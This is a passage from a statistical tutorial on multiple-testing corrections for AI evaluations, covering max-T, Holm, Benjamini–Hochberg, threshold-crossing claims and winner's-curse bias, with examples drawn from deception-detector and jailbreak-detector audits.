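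Subset pivotality can fail without producing too many false positives. Romano and Wolf's other example tests whether pairs of variables are correlated, as *ProactBench* does for its benchmark measures. Suppose measure 1 is uncorrelated with measures 2 and 3, but measures 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. In large samples, the test statistics for the pairs 1–2 and 1–3 then also have a correlation of 0.8. They would be independent if every null were true, so subset pivotality fails. Šidák proved that independence gives the highest critical value for two-sided normal tests, so a team that computes its critical value as if every null were true still controls the FWER but loses some power.

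### The dispute over how restrictive the condition is

Romano and Wolf think statisticians should avoid assuming subset pivotality, and they require monotone critical values instead. Monotonicity is easier to guarantee because it depends on how the team computes the critical values, while subset pivotality depends on how the data arise.

They prove that if the same set of shuffles is valid for every combination of nulls, the step-down test has strong control for any sample size and any number of shuffles. When no such shuffles exist, the team can use the bootstrap described earlier. They also prove that if the bootstrap correctly approximates the largest statistic among the true nulls, the FWER is at most α in the limit of large samples.

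This bootstrap keeps the real effects in the data. *New metrics for multiple testing with correlated outcomes* contrasts it with an approach from Westfall and Young, which first subtracts each variable's mean so that every null holds in the resampled data. For the three models above, resampling the original prompts gives the correct standard deviation, about 14, for the difference between models 1 and 2.

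Westfall and James Troendle replied that subset pivotality is hardly restrictive. They proved that a flexible class of resampling tests has strong control with no assumptions about the process that generates the data, and that mild assumptions make the tests more powerful. This is possible because the null hypotheses can themselves imply exchangeability. If the null for a set of measurements is that their joint distribution is the same in two groups, the group labels are interchangeable for those measurements, however the other measurements are distributed. Westfall, Zaykin and Young had already used this reasoning in genetics, where they shuffled each person's complete set of genetic markers as a unit.

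The disagreement is largely about which nulls analysts want to test. Westfall and Troendle's result suits the null that a detector's scores have the same distribution on honest and deceptive prompts. Shuffling has no exact guarantee for the weaker null that the average scores are equal. Romano and Wolf's theorem still applies to this weaker null because it requires only monotone critical values and a valid test of the true nulls, which the bootstrap can provide in large samples. Meinshausen and colleagues point out that subset pivotality is sufficient but not necessary for strong control. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* covers closed testing, Holm's method and Romano and Wolf's procedure with one set of conditions.

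*Permutational Multiple Testing Adjustments With Multivariate Multiple Group Data* (Troendle and Westfall, 2011) studies problems with the same structure as an evaluation that compares models on several diagnostics. Each null concerns one outcome (here, a diagnostic) and a particular set of groups (here, models). As in the example with three models, a shuffle that mixes all the models is not valid for testing a null about only two of them.

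One simple solution for the running example is to test the six pairs of models separately. For each pair, the team swaps only those two models' results and runs step-down max-T over the pair's 30 combinations of cohort and diagnostic, at a level of 0.05/6 = 0.0083. The chance of any false rejection across all 180 comparisons is then at most 5%, by Bonferroni's argument. The team still benefits from the dependence among diagnostics, but not from that among pairs of models.

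### What the optimality theorem requires

Meinshausen and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, compares the single-step threshold from shuffling with the best single threshold that still controls the FWER. Let ĉ(α) be the p-value threshold from shuffling at level α, and c(α) the ideal one. For any positive δ smaller than α, the theorem states that

P( ĉ(α) ≥ c(α − δ) ) → 1 as the number of tests grows.

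For example, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the shuffled threshold eventually becomes at least as lenient as the ideal threshold for a 4.9% error rate. Another single-step method could then be much more powerful only if it exceeded the permitted error rate or made further assumptions about the dependence.

Besides few real effects and small blocks, the theorem requires that the blocks of true nulls are independent of one another and remain independent under shuffling. Shuffling must also leave the joint distribution of the true nulls' p-values unchanged, and each of those p-values must be uniformly distributed. For every test, the share of shuffles with a p-value below the ideal threshold must be within a constant factor of that threshold. Permutation tests meet this last condition by construction. The number of prompts has to grow with the number of tests only if the p-values are discrete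 and cannot otherwise become small enough.

The running example is even further from meeting these conditions if the models' errors are correlated. All 24 cells in a cohort use the same prompts, so the table may have only five independent blocks. With only one real effect, the number of real effects would then be a fifth of the number of blocks.

The theorem covers only single-step tests, but it implies that step-down tests gain little over them in the setting it describes. When real effects are rare compared with the number of blocks, dropping the cells that contain them hardly changes the maximum. Step-down tests help more when many cells have strong effects, for example when most of the detectors work.

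## How the max statistic compares with other corrections

The advantage of max-T depends on how strongly the tests in an evaluation are correlated. Three papers from 2026 compare it with other corrections, using language-model results or simulations built to resemble them. The main alternatives are Holm's method, which controls the FWER, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the FDR.

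Holm's method, described earlier, compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with α/(m − i + 1). Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most q × r/m, where q is the chosen FDR, and rejects the r nulls with the smallest p-values. With 120 cells and α and q both set to 5%, Holm's method compares the tenth-smallest p-value with 0.00045, while Benjamini–Hochberg compares it with 0.0042.

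Holm's method works under any dependence between the tests. The proof for Benjamini–Hochberg requires independence or a form of positive dependence. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m makes the procedure valid under any dependence. For 120 cells the divisor is about 5.4, which removes much of the procedure's advantage.

### Simulated comparisons of 3 to 20 models

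Arawjo simulated evaluations in which 3, 5, 10 or 20 models answer the same items and an analyst compares every pair, giving 3 to 190 tests. The scores were pass-or-fail, continuous between 0 and 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. Arawjo included awkward cases, such as pass rates of 2% and 98%, scores that pile up at one end of the scale, and ratings split between very low and very high. In some datasets all the models were equally good, and in others some were better by 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations.

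The table gives the results for continuous scores. The error columns show how often each method found at least one difference between equally good models. Power is the chance that the best model differs significantly from every other model, averaged over all sample sizes and numbers of models.

| Method | Error, 15 items | 50 items | 100 items | 1,000 items | Error, 3 models | 20 models | Power |
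|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 1.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 1.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 41.6% |
| Single-step max-T | 1.2% | 4.1% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 40.4% |
| Romano–Wolf | 1.2% | 4.1% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.5% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 45.5% |

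Here Romano–Wolf means the step-down version of max-T with a bootstrap, and Westfall–Young means the version with permutations. Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by using the logical constraints among pairwise comparisons. If two of three models differ, at most one of the other two pairs can be equal, so the multipliers for the three p-values are 3, 1 and 1 rather than Holm's 3, 2 and 1.

Single-step max-T and Romano–Wolf have identical error rates because a step-down test makes its first rejection only when the single-step test also rejects. Holm's and Shaffer's methods match for the same reason. The error columns therefore test only weak control. They also make Benjamini–Hochberg look safer than it is for controlling the FWER, because the FDR and the FWER are equal when every null is true. If some models differed, Benjamini–Hochberg's chance of at least one false rejection could rise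 well above 5%.

Holm's method becomes more conservative as the number of models grows, while Westfall–Young's error rate stays close to 5%. But using more of the permitted error added very little power. Romano–Wolf detected the best model about one percentage point more often than Holm's method, and Shaffer's method matched Romano–Wolf without any resampling. Romano–Wolf and Shaffer's method also tied on pass-or-fail scores (22.8% each) and ratings (40.5% each). On subsets of real benchmark results with 3 or 5 models, Shaffer's method was slightly ahead, with 15.1% against 14.3%. Averaging may hide an advantage for Romano–Wolf in larger samples, since it was very conservative with 15 items.

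The small gain makes sense when comparing pairs of models. Item difficulty affects every model that answers the same items, but subtracting one model's score from another's cancels that shared effect. Most of the remaining dependence comes from pairs that have a model in common. For 20 equally variable models and large samples, the critical value is 3.54 with Tukey's method and 3.65 with Bonferroni's. Six diagnostics computed from the same outputs could be much more strongly correlated, and Arawjo's simulations do not cover that case.

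Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's method for fewer. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer's method whenever any model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures, because resampling can then produce too many false positives. Romano–Wolf had an error rate of 7.8% on real pass-or-fail results with 10 items. Westfall–Young had an error rate of 6.9% on simulated pass-or-fail scores with 50 items, and on continuous scores it took about 40 times as long as Romano–Wolf.

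### Simultaneous intervals with few items

Arawjo recommends Šidák's correction over max-T for simultaneous intervals with fewer than 100 items. The difference was largest for pass-or-fail scores. With 15 items, the max-T intervals all contained their true differences in 78% of datasets, instead of the intended 95%. This rose to 88% with 30 items, 93% with 50 and 95% with 100. Šidák's intervals all contained their true differences in at least 97.8% of datasets at each of these sizes. On continuous scores and ratings, max-T had adequate coverage, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Šidák's.

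This is surprising, because max-T should need a smaller critical value than Šidák's method. It happens mostly because the two methods start from different intervals. Šidák's correction can widen any interval designed for a single comparison. For pass-or-fail scores, Arawjo used the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before calculating the standard error. The max-T version multiplies an ordinary standard error by a bootstrapped critical value.

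If two models truly disagree on 8% of items, a sample of 15 items will contain no disagreements 29% of the time. The estimated difference and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval has zero width however large the critical value is. The Bonett–Price interval still has some width in this case.

Arawjo's results therefore show that a good interval with a simple correction works better than a poor interval with an adaptive one, not that allowing for dependence is harmful in itself. Arawjo also tried a bootstrap that estimates the dependence but widens the same intervals that Šidák's correction widens. The resulting intervals were slightly narrower on average, but in the bootstrap's worst case they were all correct at once only 48% of the time. By about 200 items, max-T came closer to the intended coverage than Šidák's method.

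### Rankings on four large benchmarks

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, used 2,365 multiple-choice questions per benchmark, far more than the sample sizes that cause these problems. They compared 15 open models on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and 11 on each of three other benchmarks, for a total of 270 pairs of models. Each model answered with no solved examples in the prompt ("zero-shot") and with two ("two-shot"). In each setting, Li and Ni averaged its results over 16 prompts, which combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options.

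The max-T intervals follow the method of Hothorn and colleagues, with each benchmark as one family. ARC-Easy has 105 pairs in each of two settings, so its family contains 210 intervals. Its max-T critical value was 3.513, compared with 3.668 for Šidák's method and 3.675 for Bonferroni's. The max-T intervals are therefore about 4% narrower than Šidák's, and an analyst using Šidák's method would need roughly 9% more questions to get the same precision.

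Li and Ni declared a winner only if both the zero-shot and the two-shot interval excluded zero on the same side. They found a winner in 221 of the 270 pairs. In 33 pairs at least one interval contained zero, and in the other 16 the two settings had different winners. On ARC-Easy, for example, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points zero-shot but led by 16.6 two-shot.

Averaging the two settings gives Qwen2-1.5B a 6.4-point lead and hides the reversal. Li and Ni applied max-T to such averages and got a single winner in 15 of the 16 reversed pairs. A stricter correction would not fix this, because the average difference can be real. The team has to decide before the analysis which settings to analyze separately.

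Also, 15 of the 16 reversals involve the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 88.5% to 67.7% when the two examples were in the same text as the question, but was about 89% when Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns of a conversation. So the ARC-Easy reversal, though statistically secure, depends on how the examples are formatted.

To check the error rate, Li and Ni shuffled the model names within each question, which makes all the models equal. They created 200 shuffled datasets per benchmark. Depending on the benchmark, 5.0% to 7.0% of these datasets had a false winner for at least one pair in some setting. The standard errors are 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, so the four benchmarks' rates are all compatible with 5%, though a small excess is possible. A separate simulation with 2,000 datasets gave a rate of 4.3%.

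These checks treat the 16 prompts as fixed. When Li and Ni chose winners using two of the four wordings and tested them on the other two, the direction changed in 34 of 1,324 checks, or 2.6%. The max-T guarantee covers variation between questions but does not extend to wordings that the team did not try.

### Searching for patterns in a model's errors

A search for the kinds of question a model gets wrong resembles the 120-cell table more closely than a ranking does, because the candidate explanations overlap. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find renewal codes in documents made of linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. They then examined ten yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether a question had a "long chain", meaning that finding the code took three table lookups instead of one. Five of the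 ten were combinations of simpler properties.

For each property, they measured the difference in error rate between questions with and without it. They used 80 questions to select patterns and held out another 80 to check them.

| Rule applied to the first 80 questions | Patterns selected |
|---|---|
| No correction, p ≤ 0.05 | 4 |
| Max-T at 5% | 3 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 6 |
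| JANUS at 10% | 6 |

JANUS, the procedure that Repantis and colleagues propose, compares the real properties with "decoys", copies with shuffled yes-or-no labels. It sets a threshold at which the estimated share of false selections is at most 10%. A selected pattern must then show a difference in the same direction, and of at least a minimum size, in the second 80 questions. Every pattern in the table passed this second check.

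Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected six of the ten patterns, including two with p-values between 0.05 and 0.06 that uncorrected tests at 5% did not select. It could select them because its limit for the sixth-smallest of ten p-values is 0.10 × 6/10 = 0.06. A "corrected" result therefore does not always pass an ordinary 5% test.

It is also unusual that max-T selected more patterns than Benjamini–Hochberg at the same level. This is probably because Repantis and colleagues used raw rather than standardised differences in error rate in their max-T test. As with cells of unequal size, raw differences favour small groups. The third pattern that max-T selected had a 44-point difference and applies to only about 20 of the 160 questions. Properties that divide the questions more evenly rarely produce a difference that large by chance, so including them in the family made the test for this pattern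 barely stricter.

The number of selections is a poor measure of how much each method found. Five of the six patterns involve long chains, and Repantis and colleagues interpret them as one underlying problem. All three max-T selections are among these five. The only distinct finding that Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% adds is that the model made fewer errors when the rows it needed were near the ends of the tables.

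Repantis and colleagues also applied the rules to two public benchmarks, MuSiQue (150 questions, 7 usable properties) and LongBench v2 (115 questions, 41 usable properties). No method selected any pattern, even without correction. On a different split of the LongBench questions, one of 34 properties had an uncorrected p-value of 0.008 and a difference of 36 points. Benjamini–Hochberg correction raised the p-value to 0.28, and the difference was only 5 points in the remaining questions.

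To measure false reports, they shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that any pattern was due to chance.

| Dataset | JANUS selects any | JANUS after second check | Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selects any | Benjamini–Hochberg after second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

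JANUS did worst on LongBench v2, where it had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. With 1,000 decoys, its rate of false selections there fell from about 23% to 10%. Repantis and colleagues do not report a rate for max-T, but shuffling the errors makes the data exchangeable by construction, so a 5% max-T test would select a false pattern at most 5% of the time, even before the second check.

Finding no patterns on the public benchmarks is weak evidence that none exist. In simulations with one real pattern and a base error rate of 40%, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The true difference had to be 36 to 37 points for JANUS to confirm it in about 80% of simulations with the sample sizes of the first two datasets, and 46 to 47 points with those of LongBench v2. There are no such figures for max-T or Benjamini–Hochberg, but changing the correction would not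 have helped much. Even a single uncorrected test on 80 evenly divided questions needs a true difference of about 30 points to reach 80% power, by a normal approximation.

### When a more lenient error rate suits a screening audit

In a screening audit, a team wants a list of cells to examine more closely and expects some of them to be false alarms. Limiting the chance of even one false alarm may be stricter than the team needs.

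FDR control works well if the team follows it with a corrected second round on new prompts, because a false selection then only adds some extra work. With an FDR of 10%, on average at most a tenth of the selected cells have no real effect, so the team can plan its retesting around that figure.

With Benjamini–Hochberg, the team loses the guarantee about any particular cell. Suppose 30 detectors work so well that the procedure is certain to reject their nulls. At the 5% level, the next cell then needs a p-value of only 0.05 × 31/120 = 0.013, about 31 times the Bonferroni level, so a doubtful result can pass because the other results are strong. The procedure's 5% limit on the expected share of false rejections applies only to the complete list. If the team reports just the selected cells in one cohort, the share of false ones among them may be much higher. Repantis and colleagues point out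 that filtering the list through a second check can break the guarantee in the same way.

A team that can tolerate a fixed number of mistakes can control the k-FWER, the probability of k or more false rejections. Lehmann and Romano showed that testing each of m cells at level kα/m controls it at α. The expected number of false rejections is then at most kα, so the probability of k or more is at most α. For k = 3, α = 0.05 and 120 cells, the level is 0.00125, three times Bonferroni's. A team can also adapt max-T to k = 3 by recording the third-largest statistic in each shuffle instead of the largest.

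For 120 independent cells and two-sided normal tests, this lowers the critical value from 3.52 to 2.70. An effect that a single 5% test would detect 80% of the time is now detected 54% of the time, compared with 24% under ordinary max-T and 34% under the kα/m rule. But the gain can disappear when diagnostics overlap. If the six diagnostics are identical, false rejections come in groups of six, so the third-largest statistic always equals the largest. The critical value is then 3.02 under either method, and the weaker guarantee brings no gain in power.

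Controlling the k-FWER also gives little assurance about short lists. With k = 3, a list of one or two cells could consist entirely of false alarms without violating the guarantee. The k-FWER is better suited to audits where the auditors expect dozens of real effects and two mistakes would hardly matter.

A third option is to limit the false discovery proportion, the share of an audit's rejections that are false. An FDR of 5% allows a procedure that makes no false rejections in nine audits out of ten, but in the tenth, half of its rejections are false. Overlapping diagnostics make such uneven results more likely. Controlling the proportion means keeping it at or below a chosen value γ with probability at least 1 − α. With γ = 0, this is the same as controlling the FWER, and with α = 0.5, it limits the median proportion instead of the average.

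*Resampling-based multi-resolution false discovery exceedance control* (Hemerik, 2025) extends max-T to do this with the same shuffled statistics. The number of statistics above a threshold in a shuffle is a cautious estimate of how many of the real rejections at that threshold are false. For each shuffle, the team finds the highest threshold at which this number is still more than a share γ of the real rejections, then uses the 1 − α quantile of these thresholds as the critical value.

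Suppose γ is 10%, α is 5%, and the method rejects 40 of the 120 nulls. With 95% confidence, at most 4 of the 40 rejections are false. Unlike FDR control, the method also limits false rejections among the strongest results, because the 10% limit holds at every stricter threshold simultaneously. With the same 95% confidence, at most 1 of the top 19 rejections is false, and none of the top 9 is, since 10% of 9 is less than one.

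The gain in power appears only when many nulls are false. If the method rejects fewer than 1/γ nulls (10 here), ordinary max-T rejects exactly the same ones, because a single false rejection among so few would exceed the permitted share.

Hemerik's proof for finite samples also makes a stronger assumption than max-T does. The empty cells must be exchangeable even given the statistics in the cells with real effects. That could fail in the running example, because the models answer the same prompts and the diagnostics are computed from the same outputs. Hemerik found no simulation in which ordinary exchangeability was insufficient, and proved that the stronger assumption becomes unnecessary as samples grow. For an audit with small cells, the guarantee therefore rests partly on simulations.

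## What a threshold-crossing statement claims

The corrections compared so far all limit false rejections of null hypotheses. Safety reports often make another kind of statement, that a score passed a level that matters for a decision. Suppose the team in the running example will rely on a deception detector only if its AUROC is above 0.70, and one detector scores 0.72 in one cell. The team could then make any of these statements:

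- Observed crossing: the score on these prompts is above 0.70.
- Inferred crossing: the detector's true AUROC, on unlimited prompts of the same kind, is above 0.70. The null hypothesis is that the true value is at most 0.70.
- Discovery claim: the detector carries some signal. The null hypothesis is that the true value is 0.50.

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, calls a null of no effect a "nil null" and any other null a "non-nil null". When a non-nil null covers every effect too small to matter, psychologists call the test a minimum-effect test. The usefulness of such a test depends on how well researchers choose the cutoff between effects that matter and effects that don't. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (2025), a review of studies that used these tests, found that researchers often did not justify the cutoff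 properly and sometimes chose it after collecting the data.

### One score, three answers

With about 80 honest and 80 deceptive prompts, an AUROC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.04. This puts the score (0.72 − 0.50)/0.04 = 5.5 standard errors above chance, well beyond the Bonferroni critical value of 3.53 for 120 two-sided tests, so the discovery claim holds after correction over the whole table.

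But the score is only half a standard error above 0.70. Its one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.72 − 1.645 × 0.04 = 0.654, so the true value could easily be below the cutoff. The team therefore cannot infer a crossing, even without correction for multiple testing. For a score of 0.72 to have a lower bound above 0.70, the team would need about 870 prompts of each kind.

With only nine or ten prompts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.12. A score of 0.72 still crosses the cutoff, but it is only 1.8 standard errors above chance, with a two-sided p-value of 0.067. A one-sided test would give 0.033, so if this were the only cell tested, whether it was significant at the 0.05 level would depend on which test the team chose beforehand. Neither p-value would be significant after correction for 120 cells.

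| Measured AUROC | Standard error | Observed crossing | Discovery, corrected for 120 cells | One-sided 95% lower bound | Inferred crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes | 0.654 | No |
| 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes | No | 0.523 | No |
| 0.66 | 0.02 | No | Yes | 0.627 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes | 0.734 | Yes, if the team named the cell in advance |

An inferred crossing implies an observed crossing. It also implies a discovery if both tests use the same standard error and critical value, because 0.70 is above chance. None of the other implications hold. To conclude that the true value is below 0.70, the team would need an upper bound below that cutoff. In the table, only the detector that scored 0.66 meets that condition, with a one-sided upper bound of 0.693.

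It may not be clear whether the word "threshold" refers to a cutoff or a critical value. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) searched 784 attention heads (small components of a language model) for a signal of capitulation. The best head in Qwen-7B had an AUROC of 0.840. That was above 0.821, the 95th percentile of the largest AUROC in each shuffle, but below 0.924, a threshold set two standard deviations above the mean of that head's own shuffled scores. The registered rule required the head to pass both thresholds, so Qwen-7B failed.

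Both thresholds are critical values for the null of no signal. Neither is a standard for how good a detector needs to be, so passing them would have supported only a discovery claim. The paper calls it odd that the threshold for one head exceeds the threshold for the maximum over all heads. If the head's shuffled scores centre on 0.50, a threshold of 0.924 implies a standard deviation of about 0.21. Normally distributed scores with that spread would exceed 0.849 in 5% of shuffles, so the maxima could not have a 95th percentile of 0.821. Either the shuffled scores are far from normal, or the two thresholds come from different null distributions. The paper recommends dropping the single-head threshold in future.

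### Why an observed crossing has no false-positive rate

An observed crossing describes the data, for example that an estimate of 0.72 is above a threshold of 0.70. A coding error or a wrong label could make this statement false, but chance variation in the sample could not. The statement doesn't test a null hypothesis, so there is no false-rejection rate to correct. Correction changes p-values but not estimates, so a team could report observed crossings in 120 cells and be right about all of them. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about their claim that a measure stays positive under almost any weighting of its components.

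The description covers only the answers the team collected. *New Report*, a summary by the US standards institute NIST of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set has wider intervals, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set. Even accuracy on the fixed questions has an interval, because a model may answer the same question differently next time. "This model scored above 70% on this benchmark" is an observed crossing if it refers to one run, and an inferred crossing if it refers to the model's average score over repeated runs.

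Reporting a threshold crossing without an error rate becomes a problem once someone acts on the crossing. If a detector's true AUROC is exactly 0.70, its measured AUROC will be above 0.70 about half the time. Treating every observed crossing as a true one therefore gives a false-positive rate of up to about 50% in a single cell.

### Detector thresholds that act as tests

Companies make this kind of inference automatically when they use detectors to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The detector scores each prompt and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. It is a fact that the score is above the threshold, but blocking the prompt treats this as evidence of an attack. That inference has a false-positive rate, whether or not the vendor states it.

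In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi measured that rate for five detectors from five vendors, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation classifier. At their default thresholds, the detectors rejected between 5% and 92% of paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. The prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, which collect harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the rates in ordinary traffic are probably lower.

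Punjabi then used paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. If harmless paraphrases are exchangeable, the ranking argument behind max-T also gives this test a known error rate. False positives fell to 11–23%, but detection of real attacks from a separate benchmark also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five detectors caught only 10–14% of the attacks, no more often than they flagged harmless prompts. Part of this loss may come from the method, because an attack will not stand out if its paraphrases score just as high.

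A 5% error rate blocks 50,000 of a million harmless prompts. Correcting for the number of prompts would not be useful here, because a threshold strict enough to make even one false block unlikely would let many more attacks through. The operator needs to know the error rate per prompt and how many attacks the detector misses at that rate.

### How selection inflates the cells that cross

Observed crossings in a large table can mislead even when every one is reported accurately. Suppose all 120 detectors have a true AUROC of 0.65, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.04. The 0.70 threshold is 1.25 standard errors above the true value, so each detector has a 10.6% chance of crossing it, and on average 12.7 of them will. The highest of 120 independent normal values is on average about 2.57 standard errors above the mean, so the best detector should score about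 0.65 + 2.57 × 0.04 = 0.75.

A report that lists these 13 or so cells would contain only true statements, but readers would probably conclude that some of the detectors are better than 0.70. The listed cells would score about 0.72 on average, but on new prompts they would average 0.65, and only one or two would cross the threshold again.

A cell chosen from the table needs a corrected test at the 0.70 cutoff. A Bonferroni-corrected test against 0.50 is not enough, because about 70 of the 120 cells would pass it, and rightly so, since every detector carries some signal. An uncorrected lower bound is not enough either, because there is about a 20% chance that at least one of the 120 cells has a one-sided 95% lower bound above 0.70.

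*Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. The study gave a language model different personas and measured how often it cooperated under two conditions. One persona's cooperation rate rose from 0.333 to 0.750 and passed a lower-bound test. But the study declared a capability if any of many combinations of persona and wording passed, and it did not control the family-wise error rate. Outside reviewers noticed the defect, and the paper no longer treats the claim as confirmed. A corrected analysis of the old data could not confirm it, because with six episodes per condition, even the largest difference the stricter procedure allowed would have had an adjusted p-value of 0.075. The study plans a new test with a registered family and a maximum statistic.

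This upward bias in selected results is called the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates two versions of it. One compares the winning score with the true value of the best option, and the other compares it with the true value of the option that won. A safety team that wants to know whether a particular cell is above a cutoff needs the second comparison.

Selection can bias a result even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a model worse by one standard error of the measurement. If a developer accepts the change only when its measured effect is positive, the measured effect of an accepted change overstates the true one by 1.53 standard errors on average. A team that publishes a cell only if it crosses the cutoff creates the same kind of bias.

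### How shared prompts change the bias

Errors common to all the cells do not affect which one scores highest, so the bias is smaller when cells share prompts. With a correlation of 0.5 between every two cells in the example, the highest score would average 0.72 instead of 0.75. The expected number of crossings would still be 12.7, but the actual number would vary much more from one evaluation to the next.

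Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect for eight configurations of one language model. They repeatedly drew small samples of questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and picked the configuration with the highest score. When each configuration had its own 8 questions, the winning score exceeded the best configuration's true score by 18.9 percentage points on average. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the excess was 3.1 points. The winning score exceeded the winner's own true score by an average of 21.4 points with separate questions and 3.5 points with shared ones. Both designs used 64 questions in total, but sharing them required eight times as many model answers, so part of the improvement comes from more precise scores.

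They also prove a limit that holds whatever the shape of the error distribution. On average, the highest of M independent scores exceeds the largest true value by at most √((M − 1)/(2M)) × √V, where V is the sum of the scores' error variances. For 4 models with standard errors of 0.04, the limit is 0.049, close to the 0.041 that normal errors would give if the models were equally good. For 120 cells with the same standard error, it is 0.31, too loose to be useful.

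### Reporting, re-testing and shrinking

The easiest remedy is to report all 120 scores. Readers can then check whether the scores vary more than their standard errors would explain, which they cannot do from the 13 crossings alone. In the example, the standard deviation of the scores would be about 0.04, the same as the standard error, so the scores would give no evidence that any detector is better than the others.

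The most reliable remedy is to re-test the selected cells on new prompts. The new scores are unbiased as long as the team does not average them with the old ones. But crossing the cutoff a second time is weak evidence. With 13 cells whose true value is 0.65, there is a 77% chance that at least one crosses again, so the second round also needs a test with a stated error rate. If new prompts are unavailable, the team can use half of its data to select cells and the other half to score them, although this makes the standard errors larger.

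Another option is to shrink each score toward the average of the table:

shrunken score = average + h² × (score − average).

Here h² is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between cells. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* derives the same relationship for candidate changes to a model. To estimate h², the team subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the scores and divides the result by that variance. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the errors have one of 0.04, the variance of the scores is 0.0009 + 0.0016 = 0.0025, and h² is 0.36. If the average score is 0.65, the highest of 120 scores would be about 0.78, and shrinkage would reduce it to about 0.70.

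Shrinkage assumes that the true values follow a roughly normal distribution. If a detector's true AUROC were 0.80, its estimate would also shrink to about 0.70. When the diagnostic measures a hazard, the team is looking for exceptional cells, so it should publish the original scores alongside the shrunken ones.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the bias without assuming a normal distribution. They rank the models on a random sample of tasks, smaller than the full benchmark, and record how much the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They repeat this thousands of times, average the excess, and scale it down because the full benchmark has more tasks. They use smaller samples because the ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, can fail when models are tied or nearly tied.

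On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the top two of 173 entries in a February 2026 snapshot tied at 79.2%. The method estimated that luck had raised their scores by 0.9 points. Both measured scores would have crossed a cutoff of 79%, but the adjusted scores of 78.3% would not. Xu and colleagues also report that 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. That comparison is rough because luck had probably raised each previous leader's score too, so part of the bias cancels in the difference.

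Xu and colleagues tested the correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They warn that the method can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise. It also accounts only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes, not for variation between runs or any training on the test questions.

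### When an audit of fixed data needs no correction

Bae (2026) argues in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* that most results of a dataset audit need no family-wise correction. The audit covers Nemotron-Personas-Korea, one million invented Korean personas that NVIDIA released in April 2026, and checks whether combinations of attributes, such as sex and occupation, match official statistics. For each pair of attributes, Bae calculates Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, in the dataset and in the official figures. The audit flags the pair if the dataset's value is less than 0.7 times the official one. For sex and occupation, V is 0.209 in the dataset and 0.362 in the official figures, a ratio of 0.578, so the audit flags the pair.

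Bae describes most of the audit's results as "deterministic audit contrasts rather than null-hypothesis tests" and says a single correction for them would be misleading. This is right for statements about the released files. Anyone who applies the same rules to the same million records will get 0.578, however many other ratios Bae calculated. Bae calls the 0.7 cutoff a "fixed heuristic". The same reasoning applies to a safety report that a model gave harmful instructions in response to 3 of 500 listed prompts.

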